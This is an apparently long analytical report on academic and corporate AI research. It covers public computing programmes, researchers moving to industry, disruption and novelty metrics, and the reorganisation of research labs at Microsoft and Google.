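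Studying a finished model has limits, though. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with training code that anyone may freely use. Outsiders can examine the internals of an open-weight model in detail, but they usually cannot retrain it with one thing changed, which is the ordinary way to identify causes. Access to 45 of the 95 models was mainly through an interface that returns answers while the weights stay on the company's servers, so academics can test these models but can't look inside them.

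### Public computing in the United States

Besiroglu and colleagues argued that governments should give academics more compute and direct it to work that companies are likely to neglect. Their examples include explaining and checking large models, making them safer, building models for problems with little commercial return, such as neglected tropical diseases, and exploring uncertain ideas that might bring large benefits. Existing programmes only partly do this.

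The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computing, data and models contributed by federal agencies, universities and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, leads it. The pilot began in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. That month NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

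The award of $7 million a year pays for a national portal, training, user support and coordination, but the chips have to come from elsewhere. More than 25 private partners contribute, including large technology companies. So some academics who want to study AI independently of companies do it on computing that companies donate. This may be a good bargain, since spending on coordination brings in resources that universities could not otherwise get, but companies can withdraw their donations, so universities have less secure access than they would with their own machines.

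NSF said in August 2026 that access to AI infrastructure was still "highly uneven" across the country. It announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, in which states, universities, charities and companies would pool money for shared computing. Here too, NSF would pay mainly for coordination, technical staff and teaching, and its partners would supply most of the hardware. If NSF funds all ten, each would get about $10 million, less than half of what Harvard is considering spending on one cluster.

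Much larger sums are going to the use of AI in other sciences. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and AI tools to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to scientific discovery. According to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026), Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The department also announced $100 million for four-year PhDs that combine AI with science or engineering. A chemist who uses this computing to search for new materials may do excellent fundamental research in chemistry, but that work does little to explain why LLMs work or whether a different design would do better. NAIRR's stated goals include speeding up discovery in other fields, but also making AI easier to interpret and more secure.

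### Public computing in Britain

The British government bought machines more directly. Its AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) records a £1 billion commitment to expand the resource's capacity at least 20-fold by 2030, for academics, other public researchers and small companies.

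Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports a favourable evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and found that 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Those users have an interest in keeping free computing, and their answers don't show what they would have done without it.

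Capacity was enough during the period the consultants studied, but they saw signs that it was becoming tight. One reason is that the government has begun allocating time through Sovereign AI, its venture fund for technology start-ups, so academics now share the machines with companies developing products. The machines have also fallen in a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, Isambard-AI from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th between November 2025 and November 2026.

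The consultancy Technopolis separately forecasts that British demand for AI computing will rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, about 30-fold. The starting figure looks too high, because supplying it would take about four million H100s running day and night, close to a quarter of the worldwide capacity that Stanford HAI counts. It may include a lot of unmet demand. The shares are more useful than the totals. National facilities provide just under a third of the computing that British academics use, and about 15 percent of the country's advanced computing overall. As Salmon notes, the survey behind these figures probably drew too many answers from people who already use national facilities, so the true shares may be lower.

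Britain has also tried spending on people and ideas, giving £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London in June 2026. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, describes this as a more grassroots approach, which Britain took because it cannot match the cash and compute of big technology companies. At Harvard's price, the money would buy perhaps 3,500 GPUs, far fewer than in xAI's 2025 cluster. If the laboratories spent it on researchers and moderate amounts of computing, it could support a lot of work like the university papers of 2025.

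### American grants outside universities

Computing programmes help academics only if they also have grants to pay students and staff, and such grants became less certain in the United States in 2026. NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). That is about ten times what NSF has announced for NAIRR's operations center and the regional hubs combined.

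The government also wants to change who receives the money. In July the White House published a science strategy, *Science: A New Golden Age*, and a memorandum on research priorities. *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) warned that the two documents could disrupt which scientists, groups and projects the government funds. *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026) described the plan as a response to China's progress. By October the administration had directed NSF to fund organisations that tackle national priorities, often bypassing universities (*Will US' shift away from university-based research catch on?*, Times Higher Education, 2026). A former head of a research council told Times Higher Education that this might embolden people in Britain who favour the same approach.

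NSF already has a $1.5 billion initiative for large scientific bets, X-Labs, which Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, calls the first of its kind in the federal government. NSF has invited proposals from teams working on AI for physical systems, a subject outside ordinary chatbots. Supporters see X-Labs as a larger version of focused research organisations, independent teams that each work on one defined scientific problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* argues that such teams can build tools and infrastructure for whole new fields, which a professor with a few students would struggle to do.

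NSF's leadership denies that it is abandoning basic science. In September its acting head, Brian Stone, wrote to researchers that the agency was "redoubling our commitment to foundational research." He promised one set of grants for discovery, which would not require applicants to plan for later development, and another for turning discoveries into applications, with companies sharing the cost where appropriate. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026), Stone also wrote that industry and philanthropy now play a growing part in basic research. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected the day after Stone's letter in *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026).

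A new independent AI team with steady funding, its own engineers and no product to sell might do more fundamental or exploratory work than a university group that has to apply for small grants every three years. It might also follow national priorities so closely that it becomes another applied laboratory. Universities would more predictably lose some funding for PhD students, because a grant to a professor usually pays for them and a grant to an independent laboratory need not. Companies, start-ups and the new laboratories all recruit from those students.

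## Researchers who move from universities to companies, and how new their work is

Companies hired 21 percent of the people who finished AI doctorates in North America in 2004 and almost 70 percent of those who finished in 2020. Nur Ahmed, one of the researchers behind these figures, told MIT Sloan that universities will have fewer people to train the next generation. Another worry is that people who join companies may stop pursuing unusual ideas. Several groups have tried to measure this, and their results conflict.

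### Where new PhDs go

The share of new AI PhDs going to companies rose fairly steadily from 40.9 percent in 2011 to 70.7 percent in 2022, according to Stanford figures cited in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026). Over the same period, the share going to universities fell from 41.6 percent to 20.0 percent. The company share hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, so it may have levelled off, but the figures stop before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

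Many of these company jobs have little to do with leading AI laboratories. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 authors at 89 computer science conferences worldwide with their online career profiles. Three years after graduating, 39 percent of the 2005 PhD graduates worked in industry, compared with 53 percent of the 2020 graduates. The share on the tenure track, the usual route to a permanent professorship, fell from 26 to 15 percent. The 53 percent is lower than the figure of almost 70 percent for new AI PhDs in 2020, probably because it covers all of computer science. The share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 percent, so about four in five of the 2020 graduates in industry worked somewhere else. The six do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which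 were still small when most of these people were looking for work.

Publication records are a poor way to follow people who leave universities, because many of them stop publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) instead links papers to confidential US Census Bureau employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. Industry employed 48 percent of them in 2001 and 68 percent in 2019. The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s, and among those under 40 it reached 6.6 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of the leavers were still in industry five years later. The study counts anyone with a published paper and a university wage as an academic, including many PhD students, so a student who graduates and joins Google counts as leaving, just as a professor who resigns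 does.

After 2017, young researchers also moved more often to "incumbents", which the study defines as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate of moves to other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the Transformer, which gave an advantage to companies with a lot of data and computing power. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may come from the study starting to count Google as an incumbent.

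### Pay, computing power and data

An industry AI researcher at the 99th percentile of pay earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Pay for an academic at the same percentile rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew about fivefold. The records leave out unexercised stock options and gains on shares, so the true gap was probably larger. Akcigit and colleagues also found that people who moved from a university to a company ended up earning 63 percent more than similar people who moved between universities. Among scientists in general, the premium was 23 percent.

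Offers to a few people have since become much larger. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, more than 20 times the 2021 figure for the 99th percentile, even after inflation. Schneier and Sanders also point out that researchers care about more than money, since they accept salaries about 20 percent lower for company research jobs that allow publication than for similar jobs that forbid it.

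Professors who leave often mention computing power before pay. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it would be very hard to leave a company's research resources and go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students, according to *Top US Professors Leave in Batches to Join OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Giants* (Zhang, 2026), the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's summary of a report by The Information. Companies also have data that universities lack. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, said she worries about losing professors because companies offer data, computing power and the prospect of lucrative share listings (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026).

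Departures appear to have sped up in 2026, and Gonzalez said that they had risen sharply that year. Zhang lists two professors who joined Meta in July and one who went to Google DeepMind on leave in March. One of the two who joined Meta, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, had supervised a PhD student who built Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. *AI Has Sped Up Science and Is Hollowing Out Universities* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr, cites a rough count by The Atlantic that found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. That is a small fraction of the professors who work on AI, and without an earlier count it cannot show a trend.

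AI companies now recruit well beyond computer science. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced minutes after winning a Fields Medal that he would join OpenAI's safety division. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economists since May to study AI's effect on jobs. Some of these people may do fundamental research at their new employers, and none was hired to build a chatbot. Tiku also describes a concern that corporate backing can distort how the economists approach their subject.

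There is little sign of a reversal. Gonzalez described an ideal cycle in which academics spend time in industry and then bring what they learned back to their students, but he expects most colleagues now on leave to stay in industry. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang cite a study of distinguished computer scientists that found moves in both directions between universities and companies, though returning is probably easiest for people this senior. Other academics keep their university post and also take a company job. Akcigit and colleagues found that after 2017 a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs.

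### Whom companies recruit

Companies recruit heavily among people who publish well in AI, so it is hard to tell how a move changes someone's work. Miserocchi and colleagues found that PhD graduates with more AI papers were more likely to join one of the six large firms and less likely to get a tenure-track job. The reverse was true for papers in other areas of computer science.

To find out whether publication itself causes the moves, the study used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes public both accepted and rejected papers, along with referees' scores. Decisions on papers with middling scores depend partly on luck. The study covered about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, and weighted the rejected authors so that, as a group, they matched the accepted authors in scores, background and career history.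 Among people not already at one of the six firms, acceptance raised the chance of working at one by 2.9 percentage points a year later and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdocs, the gain reached 9.4 points by the third year.

Among students and postdocs, acceptance had a lasting effect on men's chances of joining a top firm, but not on women's. It raised women's chances of getting a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points after one to two years.

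### What movers publish afterwards

Researchers who move to companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers who changed jobs within academia, so everyone in the comparison had chosen to move. Three years later, relative to the other group, those in industry were producing about 65 percent fewer papers a year and 530 percent more patents. The percentage increase in patents is large because academics rarely patent; the chance of getting any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points.

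Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six large firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, the output of those who joined firms had fallen by 57 percent relative to that of the tenure-track group. AI papers were down by 46 percent and other computer science papers by 65 percent. They estimate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers and 1,978 fewer other papers are published each year because researchers choose top firms over universities.

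That estimate could be too high or too low. The future company researchers' output had been rising unusually fast before they moved, perhaps because firms recruit people on a good run or because people work harder when they hope for an offer. In either case, some of the later fall would have happened anyway. Comparing them with new professors, who have to publish to get tenure, could also make the loss look larger than it is. But if the movers' earlier growth would have continued at universities, the loss is larger than the estimate. Akcigit and colleagues found no such difference in trends before the move, but they compared movers with a wider range of academics.

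The movers' best work held up better than their total output. Those who joined top firms became relatively more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth for citations, but less likely to write such a paper in other areas of computer science. Companies may be publishing only their stronger results, or the people they hire may do better work with more computing power.

### The disruption index

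Citation counts show how much attention a paper received, but not whether it changed what other people worked on. The disruption index tries to measure that by looking at what later papers cite together. Suppose a paper has a list of references. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

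D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

D runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that later researchers cite the paper without its predecessors, as if it had replaced them. A negative value means that they cite it alongside its predecessors, so it has strengthened an existing line of work, and such papers are called "consolidating". The table gives three invented cases, with 20 later papers in each of the first two.

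| Case | F | B | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later papers mostly cite paper X without its references | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Later papers mostly cite paper Y together with its references | 2 | 8 | 10 | −0.30 |
| Paper X also cites a famous paper, which 1,980 further papers cite | 9 | 3 | 1,988 | 0.003 |

In the third case, researchers have treated paper X exactly as they did in the first, but its score is close to zero. This is a serious problem in AI, where a large share of papers cite the same few famous ones. Missing data can instead inflate the score. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it.

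*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 studies of how disruption has changed over time. Most, including some that use no citations, report a decline, in fields from physics to music. Critics argue that missing references create much of the decline or that it becomes indistinguishable from noise after statistical adjustment. Wu and colleagues, who include several leading proponents of the decline, reject both arguments. AI is a partial exception, as one study in their list found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents became less so. A drop in one researcher's disruption score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other researchers in the same years.

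### Does moving make researchers less original?

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.7 million AI papers and 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021. It uses OpenAlex, an open database of publications, to identify researchers who moved from a university to a company. Their papers after the move tended to be less novel, less disruptive and less cited, and the decline grew the longer the researchers stayed in industry.

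The researchers who moved tended to be young, already highly cited and from leading universities. Schneier and Sanders report an estimate from the study that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The estimate compares two quite different types of researcher, so it does not describe the typical gap between people who leave and people who stay.

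Selection could explain part of the decline. A company that recruits people for their best recent papers will often hire them at a peak, and their next papers would probably look more ordinary wherever they worked. Comparing people with their own earlier work removes lasting differences in talent but not this effect. The ideal comparison would be with academics who had an equally good run and stayed at universities, or with people who turned down a company's offer. But a fall from a peak should show up quickly and then stop, whereas Jurowetzki and colleagues found a decline that grew with time in industry. That pattern better fits a real effect of company work, though ageing may also contribute.

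Selection also happens after the move, because companies decide which results their researchers may publish and have most reason to hold back the newest and most valuable ones. The published papers could then become less original even if the research did not, and publication data would not show which had happened.

The evidence on citations is also less clear than the overall finding suggests. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) reports that an earlier version of the same study found that researchers' citations rose at first after they joined companies. Miserocchi and colleagues found more AI papers in the top tenth over five years. Yue compared researchers who held university and company posts at once and also found more citations for the company papers. These results may be compatible, since the six largest firms have better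 resources than the average company and people with two posts have not fully left academia.

### Company papers and university papers

Other studies compare papers by their authors' employers instead of following individual researchers. Färber and Tampakis combined Microsoft's database of publications with records of how often news outlets, blogs and social media mention each paper. Universities wrote the vast majority of AI papers in the decade they studied, but papers with a company author received significantly more citations and more attention online. An earlier study of 15,000 conference articles from 2004 to 2016 found no significant difference in citations, so the gap may be fairly recent. Färber and Tampakis suggest that companies' hiring of the best academics may explain some of the gap.

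Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found that companies and mixed university-company teams produced more of the highly cited models that set records, and that their papers scored higher on disruption. University teams scored higher on novelty, measured by how unusually a paper combined earlier work. Researchers who use this kind of measure usually estimate how often each pair of sources in a paper's reference list would appear together by chance. A paper counts as novel if it cites sources that rarely appear together, whether or not anyone later finds it useful.

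Chow and Poon, two students at the University of Hong Kong, got the opposite result for disruption in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*. They analysed 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021 and ranked each against others from the same year. After adjustment, company papers had a 19.3 percent chance of reaching the top tenth for citations, against 9.4 percent for university papers. For disruption, university papers had a 10.3 percent chance of reaching the top tenth, against 7.8 percent for papers from companies and from mixed teams. This was a final-year undergraduate project, but it used a large sample and a standard measure, so the disagreement needs explaining.

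### A different measure of novelty

Citations take years to build up, and patents cite earlier work for legal reasons, so citation counts are not ideal for comparing companies with universities. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, instead examined the text of 17,783 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and 25,305 US patents in the same field, all from 2000 to 2022. They trained software to find the methods, tools, datasets and metrics that each document mentions.

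The researchers then measured how far apart these items are in meaning. They used SciBERT, an existing language model trained on scientific papers, to turn each name into a list of 768 numbers, so that names with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two items is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists, a standard measure of how closely the lists point in the same direction. The researchers treated the most distant 10 percent of pairs as novel, and a document's score is the share of its pairs that are novel. A paper that mentions ten items has 45 pairs, so if nine of them are novel, it scores 0.2, twice the average for papers.

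University papers and patents scored higher for novelty than those from companies after adjustment for year, number of authors and number of items mentioned, and the difference was clearest in patents. The two sectors hardly differed in how they combined methods with other methods or with metrics. Companies made more unusual combinations involving datasets, which fits their access to data that universities don't have. Collaboration between the sectors was associated with more novel patents but made little difference to the novelty of papers.

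The patent result depends on only 470 patents from universities, compared with 21,669 from companies. Universities probably patent only a few of their inventions, which may well be the more distinctive ones, while companies have reasons to patent many small improvements to protect their products. Wording could also affect the result. As Zhao and colleagues explain, companies write patent claims in deliberately general language to cover as much as possible, and general terms may be closer in meaning than specific ones.

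SciBERT may also introduce hindsight, because its training text includes papers published as late as the 2010s. A combination that was surprising in 2005 but later became standard may therefore get a low novelty score. The method could underrate new ideas that succeeded. This would affect both sectors, but it would understate novelty more for whichever one had more of its combinations taken up by others.

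### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict arises because these studies use "new" to mean different things. Novelty scores describe what goes into a paper, while disruption scores and citations describe what other people do with it afterwards. The Transformer, for example, was built largely from known parts, including attention, which earlier translation systems used. It would probably get a modest score for unusual combinations, even though it changed the field more than almost any other work of its decade. Similarly, a university group can try many unusual ideas that nobody follows up until a company makes one of them work at scale.

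This doesn't explain why Liang and colleagues disagree with Chow and Poon, since both measured disruption. One possible reason is that the index partly measures attention. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, 60 of them without its references and 40 with them, and another 900 cite only the references. D is 20 divided by 1,000, or 0.02. If ten times as many papers cite it in the same proportions, F is 600, B is 400 and R is still 900, so D is 200 divided by 1,900, or about 0.11. The score has risen fivefold only because more papers cited it. If 60 percent of the citing papers had also cited its references, the extra citations would have lowered the score from −0.02 to about −0.11.

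Company papers get more citations, so their scores should lie further from zero in both directions. A study whose sample contains many popular company papers that introduce new methods will find that companies are more disruptive. A broader sample, with more company papers that extend existing methods, can show the reverse. Differences in how long each study counts citations and how it treats mixed teams could also contribute to the disagreement. Both studies find that companies get more attention.

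*The field factor*, a 2026 study of science in general, found that fields in which companies publish more also show more novelty, and that this relationship comes mainly from university papers. Companies may be attracted to fields that are already full of new ideas, so the finding doesn't show that they cause the novelty, but it counts against the view that a strong company presence crowds out original work at universities.

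Almost all of these data come from before ChatGPT. Jurowetzki and colleagues' data end in 2021 and Zhao and colleagues' in 2022. Miserocchi and colleagues' data run to 2023, but they need five years of records after each move, so they could include no moves after 2018. The employers in these studies were therefore often the relatively open laboratories of the 2010s. Someone who joined Google Brain in 2016 probably had more freedom to choose a subject and publish on it than most people who join a large company laboratory today. If so, these studies understate how much a move now changes a researcher's work.

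## How company laboratories were tied to products

Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Meta put FAIR under its head of products in 2024, and in September 2026 Microsoft moved one of its AI research groups into Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models. Publication records don't show changes like these, because a paper can list the same company even when its author has a new manager, fewer chips and a release to help with.

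The evidence comes from company memos and from current and former laboratory staff. Memos are reliable on who reports to whom, but much less reliable on whether researchers lost any freedom. People who resigned know what the work was like, but many have a grievance or a new employer that may bias their accounts.

### How a firm redirects its researchers

A company can usually discourage a line of research without forbidding it, by changing who the researchers report to, their share of the computing power, their deadlines, or the chance that anybody will use what they find.

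It matters whom the head of a laboratory reports to, because the head has to defend decisions about which projects to staff and whom to promote. A project that might produce results in ten years has some chance if the head reports to someone who runs the whole company or all of its research. A head of products has to ship something this year and will reasonably ask how the project helps. Microsoft changed this reporting line in September 2016, long before ChatGPT, when it put Microsoft Research into one group with its AI product teams. Harry Shum, who ran the group, said he had been trying to make the laboratory "even more of a value-creation engine," according to Microsoft (2016).

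Whether an idea gets a fair test depends on computing power. A researcher with a new way to train an LLM has to show that it beats a baseline, an existing method tuned as carefully as possible, and good baselines take a lot of compute and engineering. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that at Microsoft Research after ChatGPT, one person with a clever idea would probably arrive late and with baselines too weak to convince anyone. A manager who gives most of the chips to the next model can therefore stop an idea without ever evaluating it. Outsiders almost never see how the chips are allocated.

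Release deadlines favour quick results. A new design might need three months of small tests, six months of larger ones and three more months of engineering before it can go into a commercial model. If the company releases a model every six months, the design misses the next release and at best makes the one after it, while someone who cleans up the training data in six weeks can contribute to the next one. In a February 2025 memo quoted in CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff that the company needed "lots of ideas that we can test quickly." Brin was still asking for research, but for the kind that gives quick results.

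The last tie to products is the need to get finished results into use. Somebody has to persuade the team that trains the main model, or a product team, to adopt them. AI Frontiers, a group inside Microsoft Research, did this with AutoGen, a free tool for coordinating several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The group developed it in late 2023, and within a year Microsoft had turned it into a studio that businesses could use with little programming, according to Tech Brew's *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents* (2024). Researchers who want their work used will drift toward problems that product teams already have. But a laboratory with no way to get its results used can end up like Xerox's PARC, which was free to invent things that other companies then sold, so plenty of scientists welcome closer ties to products.

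The table lists the main structural changes at Microsoft, Google and Meta. OpenAI has no row because it began as a laboratory and added products later.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Microsoft | Microsoft Research joins AI product teams in one group |
| April 2023 | Google | Google Brain and DeepMind merge |
| October 2023 | Microsoft | Microsoft Research founds AI Frontiers |
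| 2024 | Meta | The chief product officer starts to oversee FAIR |
| June 2025 | Google | DeepMind's technology chief also takes charge of AI-powered product development |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft AI forms a Superintelligence team |
| March 2026 | Microsoft | Microsoft Research gets a new head |
| August 2026 | Google | Demis Hassabis stops running Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | Microsoft | AI Frontiers moves into Microsoft AI |

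### Microsoft

John Langford's account of one of these moves is the most detailed from any departing researcher. Langford was a founding member of Microsoft Research's New York laboratory and a former president of the International Conference on Machine Learning. He helped set up AI Frontiers and resigned after Microsoft transferred it.

After ChatGPT, he thought Microsoft Research needed more organisation to get anything done, and he had not been trying to preserve the old way of working, in which each scientist follows a private interest. AI Frontiers had about 50 people and chose its projects through a mix of direction from managers and argument from researchers. It was often badly short of compute. Most of the group worked on agents, including AutoGen and Fara, which operates a computer for its user. Several people in New York worked on new methods for LLMs themselves. One was Dion3,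 an improved version of Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. Another was the Full Bandwidth Transformer, which feeds some of a model's own computation back into it so that a small model can do more.

AI Frontiers was never devoted solely to pure science. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, the group's page before the move, promised researchers freedom to pursue ideas, along with focused execution and real-world impact. Some of the agent work was already close to product work. The New York projects were nearer to fundamental research, though all of them concerned the dominant kind of model.

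Meanwhile Microsoft was building a second AI research organisation. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, formed a Superintelligence team to build the company's own advanced models. He wrote in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that he wanted it to be the best place in the world to "research and build AI," and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) quotes him as looking for people with more fundamental research skills. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, he then hired several, including Ali Farhadi, the non-profit's former chief executive, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led its open language model OLMo. Both kept their posts at the University of Washington. The Decoder links the hiring to Microsoft's wish to depend less on OpenAI for its models.

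Microsoft Research changed leaders at about the same time. Peter Lee, who had run it since September 2022, moved in March 2026 to a new post as president of Microsoft Science, which covers physical, biological and medical research, and Igor Tsyganskiy took over the laboratory. Lee said he wanted fewer management duties and more time for technical work, beginning with simulated patients for medical research, according to GeekWire. About six months later he announced that he was leaving the company (Stiffler, 2026, *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*). Neither announcement attributes his decision to a conflict over AI research.

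In early September Microsoft transferred AI Frontiers to Microsoft AI. Langford concedes that the merger could look sensible, since each organisation was ahead of the other in places. But he criticises the people in charge, who had come from Inflection, the start-up Suleyman ran before joining Microsoft. He summarises their philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research", where scaling means making models better by making them bigger. He writes that an organisation that only scales models puts most of its effort into getting, making and refining data, which was far from what his colleagues did. He also thought the new managers did not much want his colleagues.

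He gives the business case for the other side fairly. Bigger models do predict better, and returns to scale are far more predictable than returns to research. An invented example shows why this matters so much to a manager. Suppose a company can spend a block of compute either on a larger version of its model, with a 90 percent chance of cutting the error rate by 5 percent, or on a new design, with a 10 percent chance of cutting it by 60 percent. The average gain is 4.5 percent for the larger model and 6 percent for the new design, but a manager who picks the new design has nothing to release nine times out of ten. A company that could run ten independent projects of this kind would have a 65 percent chance that at least one worked. The choice depends partly on how many such projects a company can run at once, and partly on whether it judges its managers by one release or by several years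 of them.

Langford thinks Microsoft AI has miscalculated. He cites experiments at the Chinese company ByteDance suggesting that a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer might match a model twice its size. If so, the method would halve the cost of training and running a model, in an industry whose investment is approaching a trillion dollars. The published results are more modest. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models with one billion weights, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, did as well or nearly as well as ordinary Transformers trained on about 50 percent more tokens.

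At six operations per weight per token, a run of that size takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 needed. A manager could reasonably doubt that the advantage would hold in a model trained with thousands of times more compute. Testing this would require a very large run, which would need approval from the same people who have to be convinced. Langford writes that while he was at Microsoft AI he could not get new methods into use or even seriously considered.

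Langford could have gone back to Microsoft Research, but he saw little hope of getting an innovation adopted from outside the division that trains the models if he could not do it from inside. He also felt that Microsoft had broken an unwritten bargain, in which good work leads to good things, by moving a successful group without its consent. Economists found that some scientists will accept lower pay for this bargain. Langford writes that the other founding leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion, and that AI Frontiers will take no interns in the coming year.

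Microsoft describes the same move much more calmly. On the group's web page, updated on September 14, Microsoft says that AI Frontiers joined Microsoft AI and will continue its research on agents and models there, with Ece Kamar as director. EconoTimes points out that when Langford said AI Frontiers is "over," he could have meant the group he founded or the laboratory that Microsoft intends to keep. Microsoft does not appear to have answered his specific charges. The page also predates his post by almost two months, so it does not show how many of the original people are still there.

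The best evidence of the division's aims is an interview that Farhadi, who now heads the Superintelligence team, gave in late August, shortly before the transfer. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), he said that AI companies would next compete more on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment, and less on building larger models that beat others on benchmarks. He argued that a narrow model that does the job as well at a fraction of the price is the better choice for much business work.

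Farhadi's and Langford's accounts may be compatible. The Superintelligence team's models include one that writes code faster and one for cybersecurity, and the team is building a health model with the Mayo Clinic using the clinic's records. Much of that work is collecting and refining data, which Langford complained about. Farhadi also said that his team has a long list of things it believes it should do, but postpones most of them to concentrate on its main mission. Asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, he said he did not understand the term. With those priorities, the division does a good deal of research but chooses most of it for what it adds to Microsoft's products.

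The transfer involved about 50 people, and the rest of Microsoft Research is still there. According to its home page, the laboratory works on quantum computing, economics, ecology and mathematics, among other subjects, and its scientists have the autonomy to study what they believe is most important. In late November 2026 it was advertising new work on whether AI models retain material that developers try to remove from them. But AI Frontiers was the part of the laboratory designed for research on building better LLMs.

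### Google

Google owned two leading AI laboratories, which worked separately for nine years. Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had co-founded, was American, and DeepMind was in London under Demis Hassabis. ChatGPT caught Google off guard, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026), and in April 2023 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the laboratories as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge.

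Pichai and Hassabis openly tied Google DeepMind to faster progress and to products. *Google DeepMind*, which they published together, included a memo in which Pichai argued that one focused team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress. Hassabis would lead research to power "the next generation of our products and services." Dean became Google's chief scientist, and his first task was a series of large models that could handle several kinds of input, which Google later called Gemini. In his own memo, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis asked for greater speed and simpler decisions, and added a vice-president of product to his leadership team. He also created a scientific board to oversee the direction of research.

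Some of Google's research stayed outside the merged unit. Google Research kept algorithms and theory, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI, under a different executive, James Manyika. This probably protected that work from Gemini's deadlines, but it also separated the work from the group Google was counting on to train its largest models.

In June 2025 Google tied DeepMind's research more closely to its products. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took the additional title of chief AI architect to lead AI-powered product development across the company, which included getting DeepMind's models into Google's products. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that he would answer directly to Pichai in the new role.

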